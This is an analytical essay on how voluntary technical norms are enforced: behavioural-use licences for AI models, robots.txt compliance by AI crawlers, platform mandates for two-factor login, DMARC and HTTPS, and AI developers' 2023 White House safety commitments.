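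These licences have spread on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. In late September 2022, open RAIL licences covered 0.54% of its model repositories, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By January 2024 their share had risen to 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories that had any licence, partly because of the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. The total for 2022 also includes repositories without a licence, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) put RAIL licences at 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences.

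### From Hugging Face into applications

Much of a model's influence comes through applications that other people build on it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested whether licence terms carry over to those applications. They searched GitHub for Python files that mention any of 9,112 popular models and analysed the code to confirm that it loads the model. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the repository, using a table of which terms are compatible.

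They found a licence conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5%. In nearly all of these (about 34% of all links), a model with restrictions was paired with a repository under a permissive licence. Most of these pairs involved AI-specific licences, the category that includes behavioural-use terms. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a repository with a licence in the same category.

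These figures do not mean that a third of the applications broke the law, because the method detects code that calls a model, and such code often downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs. A programmer who publishes only the calling code can usually put it under the MIT licence without changing the terms of the model. Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict because they read AI licences as requiring the application to include the original terms. When they applied two older compatibility tables to the same links, the conflict rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. The older tables lack rules for most AI licences, so they probably miss real conflicts, but the gap shows how much the headline figure depends on a legal interpretation. The study does establish that somebody who reads only an application's licence will rarely learn that its model has forbidden uses.

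The evidence is less ambiguous when people publish modified models, because they are then distributing the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face and found that when a licence changed between parent and descendant, it usually changed from restrictive to permissive or copyleft. In the ordering of licences that best fitted these changes, seven of the first eight were restrictive licences, which covered Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama models or belonged to the RAIL family. If those licences require people to pass on the restrictions, many of those who replaced them probably had no right to do so.

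### Why the terms get lost

Carelessness explains much of the non-compliance, because people also neglect rules that take almost no effort to follow. Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit examined datasets, models and applications with permissive licence labels. Only 3.2% of the 4,077 models included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications on GitHub. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. A Hugging Face user can pick a licence from a list without ever adding the text, so the next person in the chain has nothing to pass on. The omission may be legally harmless in many cases, since a court could well treat the label itself as permission, but deployers can't learn which uses are forbidden from a notice they never receive.

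Incompatible terms matter less. The GPL forbids anyone who passes on the software from adding restrictions, while a RAIL licence requires them, so a developer who merges a model and a GPL program into one work may be unable to satisfy both. But in the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues found that developers could have resolved the conflict in 86.4% of cases between models and applications by choosing a different licence.

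There are also few people with a reason to sue. A company that gives away a model loses little when a landlord uses it to turn away tenants unlawfully. The rejected tenants are harmed, but they own no copyright in the model and never received a copy under the licence. The argument about buyers in the Vizio case would not obviously help them either, because they bought nothing.

Developers who do sue may have no copyright claim. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. American copyright protects human creative expression, and people choose the data and the design but not the individual numbers. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that weights probably don't qualify for protection. If they are right, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. That probably includes someone who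 clicked "accept" before downloading the model, but probably not someone who found a copy elsewhere with the terms missing.

A ban on certain uses is also weaker than the GPL's conditions, even if copyright does protect the weights. The online game World of Warcraft had a rule against using software that plays automatically. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that players who broke this rule had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because cheating did not involve copying the game or any other act reserved to the copyright owner. A developer could argue that AI licences are different because running a model involves copying it into a computer's memory. If that argument failed, the developer would have only a contract claim over a free product, as Jacobsen did before his appeal.

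### Obedience without a lawsuit

The licences can still be useful. Google banned AGPL code without first losing a lawsuit over it, and a hospital's lawyers may reject a use simply because the model's licence forbids it. Checking a licence takes little effort, and a large organisation would be embarrassed to explain why it had ignored one. For such a deployer, a behavioural-use clause can settle an internal argument about whether a project should go ahead.

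A platform can also act on a licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one of them called "XiJinPing Singing". Hugging Face staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence to justify the decision. The company at first hid details of the request, so outsiders could not judge whether the licence was the real reason. After press coverage, it revealed part of the request and said that the rights holder had made it. Such removals were rare, and by November 2023 Hugging Face's public list contained ten requests from governments and industry.

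Even companies that disliked the GPL had a reason to comply with it. A router maker, for example, would otherwise have had to replace Linux, which was expensive. Behavioural-use licences mostly lack this advantage, because AI models are easier to swap and developers compete for users partly by offering simpler terms. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that listed forbidden uses, then released an updated version three months later under the MIT licence, which has no such list. Careful deployers may still prefer a model whose licence spells out what is unacceptable, but spammers can download one whose licence doesn't.

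## Robots.txt, a voluntary rule strained by AI crawlers

For most of the past 30 years, website owners have given crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a text file that nobody had to obey. Programmers who share their code, by contrast, can use copyright against someone who ignores the licence.

These visitors are crawlers, programs that fetch web pages one after another. Search engines use them to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect training text. A site's owner can give them instructions in a file called robots.txt. A newspaper's file might look like this:

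```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The newspaper asks GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, to stay off the whole site except the press pages. The exception works because the most specific matching rule takes precedence, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining robots.txt*. A crawler is supposed to read robots.txt first and follow the rules under its own name, or those under an asterisk if the file doesn't name it. The newspaper's file has no asterisk, so every other crawler may fetch everything.

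Even if robots.txt disallows GPTBot, the crawler could still download the entire newspaper, because the server sends pages to anyone who requests them. Under the technical standard, RFC Editor's *RFC 9309* (2022), crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". To block GPTBot, the site's owner needs a password, a paywall or software that recognises the crawler and refuses to serve it.

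### Why search engines obeyed

In 1993 and 1994, crawlers were overwhelming small web servers with rapid requests. Martijn Koster, who ran one of those servers, proposed robots.txt, and members of a mailing list for crawler authors agreed on it in June 1994. The original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody". Search engines adopted it anyway, and by 2019 Google estimated that half a billion websites relied on it.

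Search engines lost little by obeying robots.txt. Publishers wanted visitors, so they mostly disallowed pages that no searcher needed, such as shopping baskets. There were only a few large search engines, and their crawlers' names appeared in every site's logs. An owner who caught one ignoring the file could block it and complain publicly. Suppose a search engine loses 10 units of value by obeying and gains 5 by avoiding wasted fetches, while a breach has a 90% chance of being noticed and a penalty of 100. The inequality B + pS ≥ c then holds easily, because the left side is 5 + 90 = 95 and c is 10.

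Compliance with robots.txt was never complete. Google's advertising crawlers ignore the rules for all crawlers, which are marked with an asterisk, and obey only rules that name them, according to Rijo. In 2017 the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, announced it would follow the file less closely because rules written for search engines were leaving gaps in its collection.

### What AI companies changed

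Search engines send readers to the pages they copy, but companies that copy pages to train models do not, and a chatbot that summarises a page may leave the user with no reason to visit it. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of Google searches without an AI summary and 8% of those with one, and clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of searches that showed one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may get summaries mainly for questions that are easy to answer.

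Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors and sells protection against bots, calculated in June 2025 that OpenAI's crawlers fetched 1,700 pages for every visitor OpenAI sent. For Anthropic the figure was 73,000, according to heise's *Obituary*. These ratios are probably too high, because clicks from a chatbot's app often don't show where the visitor came from. The load on servers is easier to verify. The repair site iFixit recorded a million visits from Anthropic's crawler in one day in 2024. iFixit's chief executive said the visits stopped after the site added the crawler to its robots.txt.

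That remedy requires site owners to know which crawlers to name. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected 582,281 robots.txt files and found 15,646 different crawler names in them. They also found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free copies of the web are a standard source of training data. A newspaper that disallows OpenAI's GPTBot but forgets CCBot may still have its articles used to train OpenAI's models.

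Large sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot more often than smaller ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites disallowed it, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found in November 2026 that 16.8% of the top 10,000 sites with a readable robots.txt disallowed GPTBot, but only 6.7% disallowed the crawler for OpenAI's search feature. Many publishers apparently still let crawlers take their pages in return for readers. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it also counted sites that refused access to their robots.txt. Under the standard, a crawler may treat a refused file as missing and fetch any page.

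The incentives now depend on how visible the crawler is. Suppose giving up a newspaper's archive costs an AI company 60, because its competitors may have the text. If the crawler gives its real name, the chance of being noticed is still 90%. With the same benefit and loss as before, the left side is still 95, which is more than 60, so the company obeys. If the crawler poses as an ordinary browser and the chance of being noticed falls to 5%, the left side is 5 + 5 = 10, and the company ignores the file. A small data broker with no reputation might lose only 20 if caught. Even with a 90% chance of being noticed, the left side for the broker is 5 + 18 = 23, so it has no reason to obey or to hide.

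### Who obeys now

The measurements broadly fit this pattern. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu and colleagues set up two websites and logged every request for six months from September 2024. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's listed AI crawlers by name. Of the major crawlers that collect AI data, only Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, ignored the file. Most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants also ignored it. The test sites held basic text and images, so the results may not show how a company would treat an archive it badly wanted.

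Researchers at Duke University examined 40 days of the university's web logs, which included 130 bots that identified themselves. According to Plagiarism Today's *Does Robots.txt Matter Anymore?* (2025), many never checked robots.txt, and bots were less likely to obey a ban than a request to slow down. The inequality predicts this, because a crawler's owner loses more by obeying a ban than by slowing down.

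Fetchers that respond to a chatbot user's question are the most disputed case. Cui and colleagues put disallowed pages on their own server and saw OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, open them, although OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that the fetcher would obey robots.txt. In August 2025 Cloudflare ran a similar test, and ChatGPT-User obeyed the file. The fetcher may have changed between the tests. By August 2026 OpenAI's documentation said that robots.txt might not apply to fetches that a user starts (Southern 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*).

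One argument for this exemption is that a person who asks a chatbot to read a page is doing much the same thing as someone who opens it in a browser, and that person doesn't consult robots.txt. The argument is weaker when the chatbot chooses the pages itself and opens 20 of them to answer one question. The distinction hardly matters to publishers, because the reader stays with the chatbot in either case. American hacking law also hasn't settled who is responsible for an AI agent's access. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that a person, not the agent, does the accessing, but as Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt, the hard part is working out which person.

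Anonymous scrapers are much harder to measure, since a log shows only the name a visitor chooses to give. To get around this, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies and changed the details for each visitor. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had come through the second crawler.

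Researchers could trace the sources of 18 chatbots. Six, including Grok and Kimi, used material collected by visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, and Kimi's seemed to rotate through many identities. Ten used material collected by the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave, in some cases with no public sign of an arrangement. None of this violated robots.txt, because the sites had no such file at that stage. But a publisher can't name a crawler in robots.txt if it poses as Chrome, and a publisher that disallows Google's crawler to keep its pages out of another company's chatbot also loses its Google search traffic.

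The researchers then took half the sites offline and disallowed all crawlers on the other half. Twelve of the 18 chatbots continued to return content from both groups. They didn't need to visit the sites again because they or a search engine had kept copies. Robots.txt can prevent future visits, but it does not remove pages a crawler has already collected.

### Publishers put up locks

Publishers have responded by refusing AI crawlers automatically. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. It also offered to write customers' robots.txt files and to block AI bots only on pages that carry advertising (Cloudflare, 2025). By September more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt file. Its blocking software checks a visitor's network address and behaviour as well as its name, so a crawler may not get in just by giving a false name.

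Cloudflare also started a service that lets a site charge crawlers. The server answers a request with a price, and the crawler gets the page if its owner agrees to pay. Large publishers were already negotiating such payments privately. Liu and colleagues found that 484 sites removed their explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and that many belonged to publishers, such as Condé Nast, that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. These publishers had disallowed the crawler partly to bargain for payment.

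Most sites don't block bots effectively. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome has a commercial interest in a high number, and some of those sites may not mind bots.

Technical blocks also keep out crawlers that few publishers object to. Tori Noble argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that crawling helps journalists investigate discrimination and lets the Internet Archive preserve pages. Noble was objecting to proposals to write publishers' commercial interests into the technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that issued RFC 9309. A robots.txt file can admit the Archive in two lines, but this works only if the Archive identifies its crawler truthfully and AI companies don't use the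 same name for theirs.

### What the courts made of the file

The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, tried to give robots.txt legal force in the United States. It accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files and argued that this broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to circumvent technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Stein (2025) dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn, and found that ignoring it is not circumvention, which requires something closer to breaking in. Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add details about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of the file, so decades of compliance did not make robots.txt an access control under the DMCA.

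Ziff Davis can still argue that copying its articles was copyright infringement. The ruling means only that ignoring robots.txt is not a separate offence under this part of the DMCA. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) also considers claims in contract and tort, which the ruling leaves open.

In 2026, a court took a different view of a real barrier. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google's search results, and the AI search company Perplexity, which allegedly used it to collect Reddit posts. Google protects those results with CAPTCHAs and other tests for bots. According to Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. The defendants argued that the tests could not count as access control because any human could read the same pages. The court compared the system to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.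 At this stage it assumed Reddit's allegations were true, so Reddit still has to prove them. Google's suit against SerpApi failed at the same stage because Google had said too little about its licences.

The DMCA lets a court award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of 100,000 fetches counted as one act, the minimum award would be $20 million. An American publisher that wants legal penalties for uninvited crawlers therefore has a strong reason to install a technical barrier instead of relying on robots.txt.

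### Europe gives the request legal effect

In the European Union, a robots.txt rule can have legal effect. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner must reserve it in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice. A disallow rule can serve as that notice, and copying the page for commercial training despite the rule may be infringement.

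The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt as described in RFC 9309. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Developers that decline to sign must still comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Liu and colleagues noticed that more sites began to disallow AI crawlers around the time the Act came into force in August 2024, though other events that summer could explain the increase.

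Robots.txt is an awkward basis for a copyright rule. Google's Gary Illyes, a co-author of the standard, explained in October 2026 that it covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). A publisher that allows search but not training can say so only if the company crawling its site offers a separate name for each purpose. Google offers Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses but that Google checks for when deciding whether pages fetched by its ordinary crawlers may train its Gemini models. Also, a novelist whose book appears on a pirate site can't edit that site's robots.txt.

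Robots.txt has largely failed as a norm against anonymous scrapers, and most AI assistants' fetchers no longer follow it. For the large developers' named training crawlers, it is becoming a rule enforced by blocking in the United States and by copyright law in Europe. Those crawlers mostly obeyed it already, so the new sanctions apply first to the companies that least needed them. Anonymous scrapers are less exposed to European fines because regulators would first have to identify who runs them.

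Small creators have gained little from robots.txt so far. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of it, though most of those said they would probably use it once they understood it. Squarespace lets customers disallow AI crawlers with a single button, but only 17% of the 293 artists whose sites ran on Squarespace had used it. Every artist's site on Carbonmade, a smaller host, disallowed GPTBot and CCBot because Carbonmade had put that rule in the robots.txt file it gives all its customers.

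## Requirements set by platforms for logins, email and websites

Carbonmade could protect every artist it hosts because its customers didn't have to do anything. Larger platforms have made users act by limiting access for those who don't. Security specialists had recommended two-factor login, email authentication and encrypted websites for years, with modest results. Two-factor login and email authentication spread much faster once a platform required them, though many organisations did only the minimum for email. Website encryption was already spreading steadily when browsers began to warn visitors about sites without it.

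### Two-factor login on GitHub

Two-factor login requires a password and something else, such as a code from a phone app, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. On GitHub, someone who takes over a programmer's account can add malicious code to software that thousands of companies install. Attackers had already done this through accounts without two-factor login on npm, a library of JavaScript packages that GitHub owns.

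In May 2022 about 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users had two-factor login, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. Many users of these platforms were programmers who must have heard the advice to turn it on. But when an attacker uses a hijacked account to publish malicious code, the victims are mostly strangers to the account's owner, so owners had little to gain from two-factor login.

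GitHub announced that everyone who contributes code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. It started with the accounts that could do the most damage. By December 2022 it required two-factor login from maintainers of npm packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022). The wider rollout began in March 2023 with small groups of users. McKay (2023) reported that selected users had 45 days to set it up, after which any attempt to log in would trigger the requirement.

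Nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16.5%, because it covers only the users GitHub selected, while the 16.5% covers all active users. Among all active contributors, including people who only comment on other people's projects, adoption rose by 54%. GitHub didn't give the starting share for that group, but if it was also 16.5%, the rise would bring it to only about 25%.

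GitHub also made compliance easier. It spent about a year on research and design, and asked users to check their set-up 28 days after enrolling so that they could correct mistakes before getting locked out. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third, even though many more people were using it. The package libraries PyPI and RubyGems also introduced requirements.

GitHub did not report whether attackers hijacked fewer accounts, and two-factor login did not stop every hijacking. In September 2025 an attacker sent the maintainer of several very popular npm packages a fake notice about updating two-factor login, captured the details the maintainer typed in, and added malicious code to the packages. A physical security key or a passkey would have resisted the trick because it works only on the genuine site, but the rule also accepted codes that a person can type into a fake site.

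### Email authentication

Anyone can write any address in the "From" line of an email. Suppose a criminal sends an invoice that appears to come from accounts@northmill.example. Three standards, which CISA's *BOD 18-01* explains in detail, help the recipient's email provider detect the forgery:

1. Under SPF, Northmill publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. The provider checks whether the message came from one of them.
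2. Under DKIM, Northmill's server adds a digital signature to each message. The provider checks it against a key that Northmill has published.
3. Under DMARC, the provider checks that the message passed SPF or DKIM for the same domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. Northmill can also publish a policy for messages that fail: "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (put them in the spam folder) or "reject".

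A message that passes all three checks came from someone authorised to use the domain. That person may still be a criminal who registered a domain such as northmill-invoices.example.

DMARC spread slowly while it was voluntary. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that most measurements before 2019 put adoption below 5%. *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (APNIC, 2024) reports that adoption was still 5.4% across 280 million active domains in 2023, and that more than half of the adopters had chosen the policy "none". Domain owners had a reason to hesitate, because a strict policy can block their own invoices if they make a mistake in SPF or DKIM.

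In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced requirements for bulk senders that would take effect in February 2024. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) defined a bulk sender as anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day. Bulk senders had to authenticate their email, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules in May 2025.

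Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the change, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Google figures quoted in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Red Sift's *2 million organizations embrace dmarc compliance* reports that 2.32 million more organisations adopted DMARC between February and December 2024, more than double the rate a year earlier. Valimail and Red Sift both sell DMARC services, but independent measurements also show a jump in adoption in 2024. The increase was small relative to the whole internet, since Red Sift was tracking almost 73 million domains.

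Many organisations then stopped at the minimum, because Google accepts a policy of "none". Länge and colleagues checked 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with DMARC rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share with the strongest configuration, which rejects all forged messages and sends the owner reports, rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports that in July 2026 only 46.9% of DMARC users among the top million domains fully enforced it, and that 58,064 domains had published the same record, which contains only a policy of "none". Larger sites enforce DMARC more often. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports that in August 2026, 64.0% of DMARC users among the top 100,000 domains asked providers to quarantine or reject messages that failed the check.

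Berezin concludes that a bare DMARC record of "none" protects nobody. That is true of the record alone, but platforms' rules add protection because Gmail can refuse bulk mail that fails SPF or DKIM, whatever the domain owner's policy. These rules leave a gap for small-scale fraud. A criminal who sends forty fake invoices in Northmill's name is not a bulk sender, and if Northmill's policy is "none", the company has not asked mail providers to block the invoices.

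### The order to federal agencies

The US government had already tried a stricter rule. On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC within 90 days and set it to "reject" within a year. Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days, and the department scanned their domains to check.

Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018) puts DMARC adoption when the order came at 8%, while Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* puts it at about 18%. SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) gives three security companies' counts from around the deadline. Agari found 74% of 1,144 domains set to "reject", Proofpoint found over 60% of domains compliant, and Valimail found half, a week before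 the deadline. The companies tracked different sets of domains, and Proofpoint also checked SPF. Mellafe's *The Coverage Gap* (2026) puts eventual compliance at over 99%.

Within a year, at least half of federal domains had reached a setting that most popular domains still lack more than two years after Google and Yahoo's rules took effect. This comparison somewhat favors the government. Valimail found that 63% of the compliant domains didn't send email, so their owners could choose "reject" without risking a lost message. The government was also instructing its own agencies, which is easier than regulating private companies. But the difference in required minimum settings probably explains much of the gap, because both groups tended to do little more than was required.

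The platforms' rules also miss organisations that rarely send bulk email. Mellafe examined 915 organisations that Chile has designated as vital, including hospitals, banks and power companies, and found faulty email authentication at 766 of them.

### Encrypted websites

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts the data it exchanges with visitors, so a stranger on the same café wifi can't read their passwords. The site needs a certificate, a file in which an outside organisation confirms that the server belongs to that web address. In late 2015 only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Certificates then usually cost money, and somebody had to install and renew each one by hand.

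In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service backed by Mozilla and others, began offering free certificates to the public. A website's server runs a program that proves it controls the site's address, for example by placing a file there for Let's Encrypt to find. The program can then install the certificate and renew it automatically. Some hosting companies used the service to encrypt all their customers' sites at once.

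Browsers meanwhile increased the pressure on websites to adopt encryption. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018, it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Free certificates lowered the cost c, and warnings raised the expected loss pS. Some invented numbers show why they would have moved different sites:

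| Site | Own benefit B | Cost c, paid certificate | Cost c, free certificate | Expected loss pS from warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blog | 10 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| Newspaper | 100 | 500 | 490 | 600 |

The blog adopts HTTPS as soon as certificates are free, because its benefit of 10 then exceeds its cost of 5. Warnings without free certificates would not have been enough, because the benefit of 10 plus the 20 gained by avoiding warnings is less than the original cost of 60. A free certificate hardly helps the newspaper, whose main expense is making sure that every advertisement and image on its old pages also loads securely. It switches to HTTPS when readers start to see warnings, because its benefit of 100 plus the 600 gained by avoiding warnings exceeds its cost of 490.

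The evidence roughly fits this division. Aertsen and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt, in its first year, was succeeding at the cheaper end of the hosting market. Google reported that 83 of the 100 most popular sites used HTTPS by default in July 2018, up from 37 two years earlier. Their owners could always afford certificates, so the warnings probably mattered more to them. But Google had also slightly favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014, and browsers offered a faster version of the web's main protocol only over HTTPS.

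The encrypted share of Firefox page loads reached half in January 2017 and 81% in February 2020. It rose by about ten percentage points a year both before and after the first browser warnings, so the overall trend doesn't show whether the warnings made a difference. They may have kept up the pace as fewer sites were left that could switch easily, or the growth may have continued without them. Government also acted early. The White House budget office required HTTPS on all federal websites in 2015, and according to CISA, agencies then moved ahead of the private sector.

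### Automatic checks and lost access

Gmail's rules are the clearest example of how a platform enforces a requirement. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender with no DMARC record gets an error code that identifies the missing record and directs the sender to instructions for adding one. Google at first slows down such mail. It can also reject messages that fail other checks or send them to spam, and it tightened enforcement in November 2025. Senders can check their compliance on a dashboard.

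For a bulk sender, the chance of being noticed, p, is close to one, and the loss S is email that customers never see. The instructions also make it easier to comply. Nobody has to accuse a sender, and Google can check one more with almost no extra effort. By comparison, the card networks' yearly assessments missed the flaw at Heartland.

However, software can check only the information available to it, and when access depends on passing a check, people put their effort into passing it. Gmail can check that a domain has a DMARC record, but not whether anyone reads the reports. A GitHub account can have a second factor even if its owner would type the code into a fake site. A browser can confirm that a shop's page is encrypted, but fraudulent shops can get certificates too.

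Gmail's limit on spam complaints avoids some of this problem by measuring a result. Senders must keep complaints below 0.3%, or about 30 for every 10,000 messages, however well they have configured their servers. The rule works because recipients can recognise unwanted mail and report it with one click. A bank's customers couldn't report that its AI agent has more access to their accounts than it needs, because they can't see what access it has.

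### A few firms deciding for everyone

These requirements probably don't count as self-regulation from below, because the people who had to comply didn't agree to them or vote on them. The platforms did enforce a professional norm in one sense, since engineers from many organisations developed the standards and security specialists spent years recommending them. A gatekeeper skips the gradual build-up in Granovetter's model by changing everyone's incentives at once.

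The norm that spread voluntarily was one among gatekeepers. Yahoo acted alongside Google, Microsoft followed, and PyPI and RubyGems did much the same as GitHub. Such a group can be very small. Google and Microsoft receive the email for 38.6% of the popular domains that Berezin measured, and the share of domains running their own mail servers has halved since 2016. These companies act as private regulators, with more control over everyday conduct than many public regulators have and fewer duties to the people they regulate.

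One objection is that platforms choose rules that suit them. Less spam makes Gmail more attractive, and hijacked accounts damage GitHub's reputation, so their interests here largely matched the public's. Strict filtering also disadvantages others. Berezin notes that a new independent mail server struggles to get its messages accepted. Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default and sells a way to charge them.

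People who think a platform has treated them wrongly may have no way to challenge its decision. Google permanently classifies any domain that sends enough mail in a single day as a bulk sender. It also offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements. If its software wrongly marks a charity as failing one of them, the charity may be unable to get help correcting the mistake. A public regulator would normally have to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court if challenged.

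Platforms can also withdraw their rules. In January 2020 Google promised that within two years Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from site to site. It postponed the change several times and abandoned it in 2024. Advertisers had objected, and Britain's competition authority had investigated whether the plan would favour Google's own advertising business. Websites could not hold Google to its promise. The competition authority might have protected them from an unfair rule, but it had no duty to give web users the privacy they had been expecting.

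### What a gatekeeper needs

The three cases suggest that a gatekeeper can enforce a safety practice under four conditions. It must control something that people can't easily get elsewhere. A shop can change its own email provider, for example, but it can't make its customers leave Gmail. The practice must also be easy and inexpensive enough that users comply instead of leaving, which is why GitHub's preparation and the free certificates mattered so much. The gatekeeper needs its own reason to act, because nobody pays it to protect strangers. And its software must be able to detect violations.

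Some practices of AI deployers would meet these conditions. A payment network could refuse any transaction by an AI agent that lacks a record of the customer's approval, and a company that supplies agents could set narrow permissions by default. A platform would find it much harder to check whether a hospital tested its system on the right patients, or whether the employee who approves an agent's decisions actually reads them. Some deployers may never need a platform's permission, such as a company that runs an open model on its own computers to screen job applicants.

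## Safety pledges by AI developers

AI developers have made several rounds of safety promises to governments since 2023, mostly with no law or gatekeeper to enforce them. These pledges are the closest test of voluntary rules inside the AI industry. Conditions favour success because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and journalists, researchers and officials watch them closely. Deployers are far more numerous, and most could drop a safeguard without outsiders noticing. A voluntary rule that fails among developers would therefore probably fail among deployers too, but success among developers would be weak evidence that the rule would work for deployers.

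### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming
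2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect the weights of models they had not released
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-made audio and images
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support work on major social problems and teach people about AI

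The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they searched the company's reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press coverage. Two team members scored every pair separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

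OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 52% according to the published abstract, though the paper's results section gives 53.3%. Results for single indicators varied even more:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
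| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Lists inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

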